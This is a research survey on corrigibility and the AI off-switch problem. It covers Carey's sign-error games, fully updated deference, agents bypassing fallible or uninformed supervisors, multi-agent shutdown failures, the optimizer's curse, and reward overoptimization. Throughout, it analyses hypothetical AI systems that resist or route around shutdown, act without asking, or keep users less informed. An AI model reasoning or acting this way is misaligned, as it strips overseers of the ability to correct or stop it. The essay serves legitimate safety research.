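Two hypotheses about a person are far too few, but richer models have gaps too. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers what someone wants from what she does, so it needs an assumption about how wants lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common assumptions, including that people act optimally and that they are noisily rational, as in the off-switch game. They note that the true relationship is much more complex than any of these, so all the standard models are misspecified. Steinhardt and Evans add that machine learning is good at predicting observable quantities but offers less assurance about unobservable ones, such as what a person wants. A model might predict Alice's choices well and still be wrong about why she makes them.

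*The Specification Trap* (2025) applies this to assistance games, the family that includes the off-switch game. It grants that they handle uncertainty better than other approaches, but describes Russell's version as "open within closed" because the agent can change its mind about which utility function is right only among possibilities its designers fixed in advance. The agent's own actions may also change the world so much that the preferences it inferred no longer apply.

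Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that chooses among ten actions whose value to a person depends on ten features, then gave it the wrong list of features. When features were missing, the robot obeyed less than it should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed every order. When irrelevant features were added, it obeyed more than it would have with the correct list and still learned what the person wanted. A longer list gives the robot more ways to explain a puzzling order, so it has less reason to dismiss the order as a mistake. Designers should therefore err toward including too many features, though that assumes they can think of the ones that matter.

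Milli and colleagues also tested what happens when the robot is wrong about how error-prone the person is. A robot that adopts whichever preferences best fit the person's orders chooses the same actions whatever error rate it assumes, because a wrong rate scales all its estimates by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. A full Bayesian robot, which combines the orders with a prior, is the best in theory, but a wrong rate can mislead it.

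### Carey's sign error

A missing feature is a fairly natural mistake. Ryan Carey considered a cruder one, a programmer who types a plus instead of a minus. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, changed the obedience game of Milli and colleagues so that the robot's formula for the person's reward may itself be wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the older name for assistance games.)

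In Carey's game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. Half the time the risky action is slightly better than the safe one, and the other half it is disastrous, at −50. In 90% of cases, the robot has the right formula but doesn't know θ, so it benefits from listening to the human. In the other 10%, a sign error makes the robot's formula 2 + 52θ.

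A faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, and its prior over θ is correct. But under its formula, the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, depending on θ, and the safe action is worth 1. Nothing the human can tell it about θ changes which action scores higher, so it takes the risky action whatever she orders. In the off-switch theorems, deference depends on whether a "no" can change the robot's decision, and here it can't.

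The faulty formula causes a loss of 50 when θ is 1, which happens in 5% of all cases and lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, even a perfect result in the remaining 95% would leave the average at −0.6, so no policy the human could follow gives the game a positive value. Carey then added an off switch in several ways.

| Version of the game | What a faulty robot does when told to shut down | Average value for the human |
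|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the switch | Ignores the order | Negative under every policy |
| A hard-coded rule makes it shut down when told | Shuts down | 0.9 with a simple policy |
| Hard-coded rule, but the robot can avoid the place where the switch works | Has already gone around the switch | Negative under every policy |

Under the simple policy in the middle row, the human orders the safe action first, then orders a shutdown if the robot gets into a position to do harm. A working robot takes the safe action and earns 1, and a faulty one shuts down and earns 0, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The policy works because it doesn't depend on what the robot believes. It stops working when the robot has another route to its goal, because a faulty robot that expects the human to press the switch can gain by staying out of the switch's reach.

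Carey also tried giving the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then the working robots shut down too and the game produced no value. A version of utility indifference, which compensates the robot for being shut down, succeeded only when going around the switch was slightly worse for the robot than passing it.

The average outcome depends on the numbers Carey chose. If the human always gives the best order and the sign error occurs in fewer than about 6% of robots, the first game has a positive value, because the working robots earn 1.5 on average. Even then, a faulty robot would be no more responsive to her orders. A stronger objection is that Carey assumed a bug and then showed that a buggy system misbehaves. One contributor to *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* makes roughly this point, writing that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, though some are more fragile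 than others. The contributor adds that, as far as they know, Hadfield-Menell and the other inventors of CIRL never believed it would secure corrigibility under the errors Carey introduced.

Carey answers that people want an off switch for the case in which their other precautions have failed. Any switch depends on some part of the system working, but relying on one small module that engineers can verify is very different from relying on an error-free prior, reward formula and set of action categories. This argument seems right. The example doesn't contradict the theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, because they assume that the robot's beliefs about the human's utility are sound. For the same reason, the theorems offer no protection against a mistake in those beliefs.

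### Can the agent notice that its model is wrong?

Milli and colleagues proposed a way for a robot to discover that its model of a person's preferences is missing something. In the general approach, which they call policy mixing, the robot sometimes obeys blindly and sometimes does what it infers the person would want, and the share of blind obedience falls to zero over time. In the version they tested, the robot obeys the first ten orders without question. It also fits its preference model to each order separately and checks whether the fitted model would have chosen the action the person ordered.

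The model should nearly always succeed because it has only one order to explain. It fails if no combination of preferences could make the order the best choice. Suppose a car scores routes only by time and tolls, and its passenger has three routes to choose from. She orders the one that lies exactly halfway between the others on both counts, perhaps because she likes the view. No matter how the car weighs time against tolls, one of the other two routes scores at least as well, so the car can't explain why she would single out the middle one. The robot concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying if such failures are more than occasional, but starts to act on its inferences if they are rare.

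In the simulations, a robot with missing features did better with the check than without it, and one with the full list of features did no worse. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues later tried a related idea in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, using a robot arm that people could correct by hand. The robot estimated how well any of its candidate objectives could explain a correction, and learned less from corrections that none of them explained. This reduced unintended learning in a study with human participants.

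Carey replies to policy mixing with a case in which the robot's model predicts the human perfectly and is still wrong. A person repeatedly chooses between two actions and always chooses the better one. The robot's programmers have mistakenly merged the two into one category, so the robot records the person as performing "the action" every time. The robot predicts this perfectly, passes the check, and starts to act on its own. Whenever it decides to perform "the action", it performs the worse one. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders while believing that it is doing what the person would do.

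Rob would also pass the check of Milli and colleagues, because he can explain any single approval by supposing that Alice likes eating out and any single refusal by supposing that she doesn't. Only the proportion of approvals over many suggestions reveals that something is missing. A check on that proportion would catch Rob but not Carey's robot, whose records contain no discrepancy. Each check finds certain kinds of misspecification, and Carey argues that an agent that guards against only some kinds will be incorrigible with respect to the rest.

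### The problem of fully updated deference

In Carey's games, the agent's formula contains a mistake from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI raised a problem about what an uncertain agent expects to learn, which can arise without any programming error. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains it using three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃. The AI gives each a probability of one third, and no outcome is close to the best for all three.

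Suppose the AI comes to favour U₁ and starts to pursue it, and then sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It believes that they know which function is right, so it concludes that U₁ is wrong and gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of 50% each. It can now look for the best compromise between them, an outcome m, or it can shut down and leave matters to the programmers. They will bring about outcome v₂ if U₂ is right and v₃ if U₃ is right. The AI prefers to shut down if

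0.5 × U₂(m) + 0.5 × U₃(m) < 0.5 × U₂(v₂) + 0.5 × U₃(v₃)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best achievable outcome under each function is worth 100, the best compromise 50, and whatever the programmers would achieve 70. The AI then shuts down because 70 is more than 50, even though it believes it could do better than the programmers if it knew what they know. The argument works only if the candidate functions conflict and the programmers are reasonably good at pursuing the right one. If U₂ counted only paperclips and U₃ only staples, an AI could fill half the universe with each, and it would probably rate that above anything the programmers would do.

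So far this is the off-switch game with more options. The difficulty is that the AI can also avoid being shut down, find out whether U₂ or U₃ is right, and then pursue the right one. If it expects to have a 95% chance of identifying the right function, and a wrong guess is worth nothing, this plan is worth 95. Shutting down is worth 70, so the AI prefers the plan, as it would at any probability above 70%.

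Good's theorem gave the robot in the off-switch game a reason to wait for the human's decision, but it now gives the AI a reason to resist her. An AI that can study her past behaviour, read what she has written or ask her questions doesn't depend on that one decision for information, and it would lose all its other sources if it were switched off.

The AI in the example resists while it is still split evenly between U₂ and U₃, so people can't rely on its deference even before it has finished learning. It doesn't need to know what it will learn, only to expect that it will learn and that the knowledge will be useful if it is still running. Arbital's entry concludes more generally that an AI able to predict that it will eventually want to act without human interference has reason to behave that way already. The entry suggests that reasoning at a high human level, or perhaps somewhat below it,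 would be enough for this.

Designers would remove the AI's reason for deferring if they made it believe that it couldn't learn any more. The AI in the example shuts down because it believes that people behave differently depending on which utility function is right, which would let it learn from watching them. If nothing could resolve its uncertainty, the AI would pursue the probability-weighted average of the remaining functions. That average is itself a fixed utility function, so people would have the same trouble switching the AI off as they would with any other agent that has one.

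According to Arbital, designers would like an AI that believes its own reasoning about values will reach the wrong conclusion even after it accounts for that belief. The entry compares this to a puzzle in decision theory called Death in Damascus, in which a reliable predictor tells a traveller that they will die in whichever of two cities they choose. Nobody has turned the comparison into a working design.

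### Does it matter if deference ends?

One reply is that an agent that has correctly learned a person's values no longer needs to defer. In the example, the programmers would achieve 70 and the AI expects to achieve 95. If they really do want U₂ or U₃, and the AI is as good at finding out as it thinks, they are better off if it refuses to shut down, and they were wrong to try to stop it. On this view, the argument about updated deference is weak because it shows only that a well-informed agent will sometimes overrule less effective people for their benefit. An agent required to defer forever, whatever it learned, would have to ignore evidence.

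The reply depends on the right function being on the AI's list. Let r be the probability that it is, and suppose that if it isn't, the AI's plan is worth nothing to the programmers. They would then want the AI to carry on only if 95r is more than 70, or r is above about 74%. The AI makes the same comparison with r equal to 1, because it gives no probability to functions outside its list. It shares the programmers' other doubts but not their doubt about whether they wrote a good list, and that doubt may be the most important reason for having an off switch.

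A public exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, which appeared in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), centred on the same point. The post illustrates Yudkowsky's argument with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and interested in what people say about it, but it no longer needs them once it knows the answer.

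Russell objected that such an AI must have started with a prior that gives zero probability to everything people might want except paperclips, which no sensible designer would write. He argued that with a broad prior, the AI would gradually converge on what people want, acting cautiously and asking permission along the way. He also doubted that the extra option posed a problem, because "do nothing and keep observing" is an action the AI can propose, and people would have little reason to object if it is guaranteed to be harmless. Even if the prior excluded the true utility function but included one that is 0.1% different, he argued, people would get at least 99.9% of the value they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve by themselves.

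Yudkowsky answered that no rule anyone knows how to write down would come that close. The AI stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth the trouble, which can happen before it is certain, and Yudkowsky expects its average estimate at that point to be far from what people value. A rule that did converge on the right values would produce a safe AI, but not one that lets people switch it off. If the designers had left out one line of the rule, the AI would not let them put it back. Astral Codex Ten did not take a side, but suggested that the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

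Russell's 0.1% is a difference in the value people end up with, and a function can look nearly right without being close in that sense. Suppose a person's life goes well only if she has enough of ten things, and the AI's function lists nine of them. The function would rank most everyday choices as she does, since few of them sacrifice the tenth thing completely. But an AI that pursued the function with great power would have no reason to leave any resources for the tenth. Whether a small mistake in the list leads to a small loss therefore depends on how the missing value interacts with the others, and neither Russell nor Yudkowsky offered a way to measure that.

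Defenders of the uncertainty approach can accept all this and still say that the argument mislabels the problem. They can argue that the AI's loss of deference does harm only if its prior excludes the true values, and that a prior misspecified in that way would damage almost any method of alignment. In theory, a designer could include in the prior every utility function that a computer program can express. In practice, as Carey points out, no computer can reason over all possible worlds and values, so designers must use approximations, which could again leave out the true values.

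Another objection is that a good reasoner would stop relying on a list of hypotheses that keeps failing. If every hypothesis on the list gave people's frightened attempts to shut the agent down a probability of one in a billion, the agent should suspect that the list is incomplete and look for new hypotheses. Rob would certainly have reason to, since his favourite hypothesis made Alice's answers far less likely than that. But Bayes' theorem doesn't generate new hypotheses, so designers would have to add that ability, and the agent may also have a ready explanation for what it sees. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes an AI that is convinced its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, the AI decides that they have a bias against admitting how plain their tastes are. Because its model allows for human error, the AI isn't surprised by the request and has no reason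 to look further.

Even granting these replies, an agent's uncertainty about values doesn't keep it correctable once it has taken in all the evidence, so its designers still need a learning procedure that gives the right answer in the limit of unlimited data. This objection is narrower than the claim that uncertainty is useless. Many researchers consider such a learning procedure extremely difficult to design, and they became interested in corrigibility because they hoped it would let people repair mistakes about values later. Uncertainty can't do that if it works only when the designers' assumptions about values were sound from the start.

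The limit may be a long way off, however. An agent has good reason to listen to its supervisors while it still has much to learn and can learn it most easily from them. Cognitive science might also produce better models of human behaviour quickly enough to keep each generation of AI adequately informed. That would make uncertainty a reasonable stopgap, but it could end while the agent still has much to learn, as soon as the agent can avoid shutdown and expects to learn the rest without permission.

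## When does a well-calibrated agent still refuse to defer?

Accurate probabilities would prevent some of the failures described so far, such as the robot bypassing its supervisor because it underestimated the probability of harm. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, simulated a cruder version of that mistake. In each of 1,000 runs, a robot saw 30 noisy choices reflecting a person's tastes, then decided whether to ask her about a new option. The robot never asked when it kept only its best estimate of her tastes. It sometimes asked when it used methods that also recorded how uncertain the estimate was.

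Other refusals would remain even if all the agent's probabilities were correct. The original theorem assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows, that the robot receives her answer without distortion, that asking her has no downside, and that one robot makes one decision. Real agents and supervisors will often violate these assumptions, even when the agent is well calibrated.

### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

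*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, models an AI assistant and a rational user who share the same payoff but each have one piece of private information. In the main example, the user wants to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant's code is equally likely to suit version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. If the code isn't run, the payoff is zero.

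| User's system | Payoff from running legacy code | Payoff from running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which kind of code she is approving. She refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff from running the code is −1, and approves on version 2.0, where it is 2, so the expected payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the user knows that any code she is asked about is modern. This raises the expected payoff to 1.75, the most they can achieve without talking. The assistant therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though it wants what she wants and its probabilities are correct.

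The assistant could solve this problem by telling the user which code it has written. She would then approve only the two matching combinations, for an expected payoff of 2, and the assistant could ask every time. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed. The same is true if its observations add nothing to the user's, as in the original off-switch game.

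Giving the user more information, but not all of it, can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant asks about all its code when the user sees only the first digit of her version number. When she sees the whole number, it runs one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. She can then approve code on version 1.1, but only the other type works there, so the assistant has to ask only about that type.

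Giving the assistant less information doesn't reliably make it defer more, either. A longer version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes a bug-fixing assistant whose repairs always help novices but can harm an expert's code unless it has many bugs. If the assistant can count the bugs accurately, it asks the user when there are few or some and acts alone when there are many. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases. In another example, the assistant has three possible observations. It always asks if it can send no messages or three different ones, but if it can send only two, it may ask arbitrarily rarely. It uses the two messages for the cases where the user's knowledge matters most and acts alone in the third.

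All these refusals raise the payoff that the user and the assistant share, so it isn't obvious that anyone should object to them. Garber and colleagues reply that this payoff may not capture everything a person wants. In the longer version, they also consider a user who infers nothing from being asked. Giving such a user better information can lower the expected payoff, in one example from 1/2 to 1/3, so an assistant might have a reason to keep her less informed. That seems more worrying than failing to ask, because it would weaken her judgment whenever the assistant did ask. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

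### When the agent doubts the answer

A calibrated agent may also know that its supervisor makes mistakes. Wängberg and colleagues model a fallible person as someone who is rational with some probability and otherwise picks the worse option, as if she wanted the opposite of what she wants. Benavoli and colleagues find this counterintuitive, but when there are only two options, every mistake does amount to picking the worse one. Let G be the average gain from a good action and L the average loss from a bad one. Under this model, acting is better than asking if

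P(good) × G × P(she refuses | good) > P(bad) × L × P(she refuses | bad)

The agent defers when the expected harm that correct refusals prevent is greater than the expected benefit lost to mistaken ones. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 5, and the supervisor stops every bad action. If she also refuses half of the good ones, deferring prevents an expected loss of 0.5 and gives up an expected gain of 0.45, so the agent asks her. If she refuses 60% of the good ones, the lost gain rises to 0.54 and the agent acts without asking. An agent that correctly predicts its supervisor's behavior can therefore still bypass her if she refuses too many good actions, even though she stops every bad one.

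Neth argues that even a rational person's answer may not reveal her preferences. Rob, the assistant that is 90% confident Alice would like the hotel, values booking at 40 and asking at 40.5. If Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. If Rob were 99% confident, with the hotel's possible values spread evenly from −1 to 99, an error rate of about one in 10,000 would be enough to make Rob book without asking.

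A better microphone would remove some of this error, but Neth points out that people also lie about their preferences, sometimes to themselves, and may mislead an AI for strategic reasons. Benavoli and colleagues partly answer the strategic worry by showing that if the robot is trying to maximize the person's payoff, she generally does best by reporting her preferences honestly. Their result doesn't address self-deception. Designers could make Rob ignore the possibility of misleading answers, but Neth objects that an agent this naive about people would do badly at many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

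### When the agent would rather not know

Neth also argues that an agent may not want an answer even when the answer is free and the agent is allowed to ignore it. Good's theorem covers only agents that maximize expected utility. Designers might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as many people do, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has shown that such agents sometimes avoid evidence.

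Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, and a free report on it is right 80% of the time. A cautious agent values a gamble by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. After a favourable report, the agent would value the action at −1 + 0.8² × 2 = 0.28 and take it. But before it hears the report, the plan to listen and act only on good news has a 10% chance of ending at −1, a 50% chance of ending at 0 and a 40% chance of ending at 1. The agent values this plan at −1 + 0.9² + 0.4² = −0.03, so it prefers to switch itself off without listening, which is worth 0. An agent that maximized expected utility would value the same plan at 0.3.

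Switching off is a fairly harmless way to refuse information. But if the outcome of carrying on were certain and the outcome of shutting down uncertain, as might be the case for an autopilot in flight, the same agent would carry on without asking.

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent updates exactly by Bayes' theorem. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real agents will approximate it, and a sensible agent will allow for the chance of error. In the hotel example, suppose Alice's answer is perfectly clear but Rob might act on the opposite of it. By the same arithmetic as before, Rob should book without asking if the chance of such a mix-up is above 1.2%. Rob refuses to defer here because it judges its own reasoning accurately, and it would ask if it overrated that reasoning.

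### When there are many rounds and questions are costly

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds. The robot proposes the first of two possible actions, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that this action is worse than doing nothing, and in a one-round game it would switch off. But 99 rounds remain, and the second action may be better. If that action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 each time, staying on to propose it is worth 0.5 × 99 = 49.5 on average, while shutting down is worth zero. The robot therefore ignores the order, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the second action in the next.

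The person could only approve the proposed action or order a shutdown, so the robot couldn't tell from a shutdown order whether she objected to one action or to all of them. Adding a third reply, "wait", fixes this by letting her reject the proposal but leave the robot on. If a rational person still orders a shutdown, the robot can infer that it has nothing worthwhile left to propose.

That inference fails if the person makes mistakes. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that a plan is good, and the person stops every bad plan but also wrongly stops 10% of good ones. After a shutdown order, the robot is still about 91% sure that the plan is good. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* suggests asking the person to approve only short, simple actions, which are easier to judge reliably. One commenter objects that small actions aren't always easy to judge, since nobody could assess an agent's internet traffic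 bit by bit.

Smaller steps also mean more questions. If a task worth 1 takes 100 steps and each question reduces that value by 0.01, asking at every step cancels the whole benefit. The best robot will therefore skip some questions, although it may still obey an explicit order to stop. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value the off switch not to penalize messages to the robot, but answering its questions still takes time and attention.

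*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) looks for conditions under which an agent can safely act without asking. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, while the person either trusts it or oversees it. She can change the action only if the agent asks and she has chosen to oversee. The designers arrange the rewards so that the game has a potential function, a shared quantity that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever only that player changes policy. Overman and Bayati prove that, if deferring is also burdensome, the person can't be worse off when the agent gains by acting more autonomously.

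One test of the idea used a simulated grid with patches of lava. The overseer knew nothing about the agent's task and picked a random move that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask near the lava and act alone elsewhere, and it reached its goal without any safety violations. In a more realistic test, two 30-billion-parameter language models learned the roles of agent and overseer, which reduced safety violations in tasks using software tools. The results are encouraging, but the theorem concerns the payoffs that the designers specified. If the designers leave out a kind of harm, the agent can gain by causing it, and nobody can override an agent that doesn't ask.

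### When several agents share a supervisor

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that would each defer alone may not defer together. It also derives when a single agent defers to the noisily rational human of the original off-switch game. If the agent's belief about an action is Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it defers exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β), where β measures how error-prone the human is.

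In the paper's example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and a marketing manager can stop either campaign. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. When σ and β are both 1, the threshold is 0.5, so either agent would wait if the other were switched off. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, and the result is a weighted average of their values.

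Although both agents aim only to increase the firm's profit, they compete to act first when both are active. Each has a reason to launch its own campaign, which keeps the manager from running only the other's. They expect payoffs of 0.39 and 0.40 if both wait, and −0.10 and 0.10 if both launch. Yet launching is each agent's best response to a launch by the other, and both launching is the only stable outcome in which neither randomizes.

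Better calibration might fix this example. The agents know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann rules out for agents with the same prior. Their priors must therefore differ, so at most one can be right. But the same failure can occur without disagreement. Suppose both agents expect each campaign to be worth 0.4, and running both adds a bonus of 0.15. Once one agent launches, the other's campaign adds 0.55 on average, which is above the threshold, so it launches too. Neither then has a reason to go back to waiting.

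Agrawal and colleagues prove that agents who defer individually also defer as a group when the values of their actions add up, but report that this failed under a range of other ways of combining those values. Their agents move simultaneously and can't communicate, so agents that could agree to wait might do better. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop had already found in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) that two robots both accept supervision only under certain beliefs. In some cases, a robot became more willing to accept supervision as the human became less rational, which suggests that designers can't rely on intuition.

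### Are these failures mild?

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* suggests that corrigibility may "fail gracefully". The disobedient robots in its examples typically pause or act cautiously, and they are unlikely to carry out the plan the person has just rejected. This is a fair description of the 100-round game, but not of the assistant that runs code unasked, Rob's hotel booking or the two advertising agents, all of which act before anyone can object. Even a robot that pauses is still running and learning, and the AI in the problem of fully updated deference avoided shutdown in order to keep doing both.

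A better argument that these refusals are mild is that a calibrated agent has more reason to ask when a mistake would do more damage. In the file-deletion game, the assistant runs the code that can lose at most 1 and asks about the code that can lose 5. In the formula for fallible supervisors, a larger possible loss also favours asking, as long as the supervisor is reasonably good at spotting bad actions. Refusals should therefore occur mostly where little is at stake.

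Neth replies that a single refusal could be catastrophic if an AI can make irreversible changes, and that nobody has shown that refusals are rare. Proofs that an agent will always defer need strong assumptions that real agents may not meet, and much less can be proved from weaker ones. The argument that refusals are mild also works only if the agent's payoff includes the harm in question and its probabilities are accurate for rare disasters as well as on average.

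## How does optimization find the places where uncertainty estimates are wrong?

The more plans an agent compares, the more likely it is to choose one that it overestimates. The harm this does depends on which plans it overestimates.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and showed that it occurs even when the estimates are unbiased. Someone who takes such estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. In the simplest case, every option is worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The estimates then average zero, but the highest one is well above zero.

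| Equally good options compared | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. But it weakens more slowly than Smith and Winkler's original paper suggested. They simulated three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. Their 2007 correction raises the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time.

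The curse can make an agent act when it should switch itself off. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans, all harmful and worth −3, with switching off, which is worth 0, and its estimates again have errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each plan has about a one in 740 chance of looking better than switching off. There is a 74% chance that at least one of the 1,000 will, and the agent will then pick whichever plan looks best.

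Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The agent starts with a prior about how good options usually are and ranks them by their posterior means, which pulls extreme estimates back towards the average. Suppose the true values of 1,000 options have a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors in their estimates. The highest estimate is about 4.6 on average, and the posterior mean for that option is half that, about 2.3, which is also the option's true value on average. Choosing the top option does no damage here because the posterior already allows for its high estimate.

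This works only if the agent knows how large its errors are. If it believes their standard deviation is 0.5, it will expect the winning option to be worth about 3.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.45. The option is still worth 2.3 on average, so the agent's estimate for the option it will act on is too high by about three times the standard deviation it assigned.

Companies face the same problem when they launch whichever version of a product did best in a trial. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that a Bayesian correction tested at Meta reduced bias more than existing methods, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the goal is to estimate the winner's value accurately or to choose well. A company can base its prior on many past trials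 of similar products, but an agent considering a plan that nobody has tried has much less evidence for its prior.

In the example with varying options, the winner is worse than estimated but still far better than a typical option, and a wider search would find a better one. So the curse alone is not a reason to avoid searching. Search becomes harmful when dangerous options tend to score higher than safe ones, or when the errors are much larger for some options than for others.

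### A check that catches 99% of dangerous plans

Suppose an agent considers 10,000 plans, 100 of them dangerous. A risk check stops each dangerous plan with 99% probability and also stops 5% of the safe ones. The agent asks a person about any plan the check stops and may carry out the others alone. On average, one dangerous plan and 9,405 safe ones pass, so a plan picked at random from those that pass has about a 0.01% chance of being dangerous.

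Now suppose that the dangerous plans have the highest scores, perhaps because they skip precautions that take time. The agent will choose a dangerous plan whenever at least one of the 100 passes, and the probability of that is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The check works as well as before, but the agent is about 6,000 times as likely to do something dangerous as if it had picked at random from the plans that passed. The table shows how the probability changes with a better check or a wider search.

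| Dangerous plans the check catches | Chance of a dangerous choice, 100 dangerous plans | Chance of a dangerous choice, 1,000 dangerous plans |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 9.5% |

A tenfold improvement in the check is cancelled out if the search turns up ten times as many dangerous plans.

The example assumes the worst about the scores, but a weaker link between danger and score also makes the agent much more likely to choose a dangerous plan. If the scores of safe plans follow a bell curve and those of dangerous plans average two standard deviations higher, the agent chooses a dangerous plan nearly 4% of the time, around 350 times the 0.01% rate for a random choice. If danger and score are unrelated, the rate stays at 0.01%.

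The example also assumes that the check's mistakes on different plans are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance the check has a blind spot that lets every dangerous plan through, and that it otherwise catches them all. The agent then makes a dangerous choice only 1% of the time. But a check can also make the same mistake every time, catching the same 99 plans and missing the same one. In that case the agent always chooses the missed plan, and repeating the check doesn't help.

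Having a person review the stopped plans doesn't help either. She would see about 594 plans, 99 of them dangerous, but never the one the agent carries out without review.

### Why average calibration is not enough

Suppose the check assigns a risk of 0.01% to every plan it passes. Across all those plans, it is perfectly calibrated. That risk is well below the threshold of one in 2,000 at which the PocketOS agent should have asked, so an agent that trusted the check would go ahead without asking, even though its chosen plan had a 63% chance of being dangerous. This is optimized miscalibration, and it occurs even when the check is right on average.

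The 0.01% is an average over all the plans that pass, so it is right for a plan drawn from them at random. An agent that knew how danger and score were related could work out the 63% and ask. The check is safe under selection only if it is calibrated given everything the search uses to pick a plan, including the score and the check's own output. Designers can't confirm this by testing random plans, because they would have to examine more than 9,000 passing plans to find one dangerous example.

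A guarantee that held for every option at once would remove the problem, because it would cover whichever option the agent chose. The simplest way to get one is to use the union bound, by which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. To keep the total risk to 1% this way with 100 dangerous plans, designers need a check that misses each plan with probability at most 0.01%.

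Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply this reasoning to scores. Suppose that an agent compares K options and that the errors in its scores have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with variance v. Leaving aside any error that all the options share equally, the chosen option's score overstates its quality, with probability at least 1 − δ, by no more than

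√(2v × ln(K/δ))

With a variance of 1 and δ of 1%, the limit is 4.8 for 1,000 options and 6.1 for a million. An agent could subtract this limit from every score before deciding whether to act alone. Because the limit grows so slowly, the agent could search quite widely without becoming useless.

The formula assumes that the errors have thin tails. If errors larger than t occur with probability 1/t², the largest of 1,000 errors is typically about 38, and the largest of 100,000 is about 380. The bound also assumes that the scores remain calibrated even when the search reacts to earlier results, as most searches do. Afrin and Shihab prove that the bound still holds if the errors are well behaved given everything the search has seen, but they warn that this condition can fail when training keeps changing the system that produces the options.

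They also tried to certify a bound from data without assuming a bell curve. On a set of school mathematics problems, their certificate was valid but too loose to be informative in all 855 cases they tested. They estimated the variance from 80 pairs of answers, but a useful certificate would have needed about 100,000.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) goes further, arguing that developers cannot locate in advance the point at which optimizing an imperfect objective becomes harmful, so general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. This argument is strongest when nobody knows how the errors are distributed, because developers then cannot calculate a margin. They can use the formula to calculate one if they know the tails are thin.

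### Learned rewards and ensembles

Language models go through a form of this search during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what people want.

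At first, a higher proxy reward usually goes with better answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimization then pushes the language model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features such as length can dominate the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2023, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true objective. As training went on, the proxy and true reward diverged, which researchers call reward overoptimization. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of the same problem in agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. Small errors in the model can become dangerous because the agent looks for actions whose results the model overestimates.

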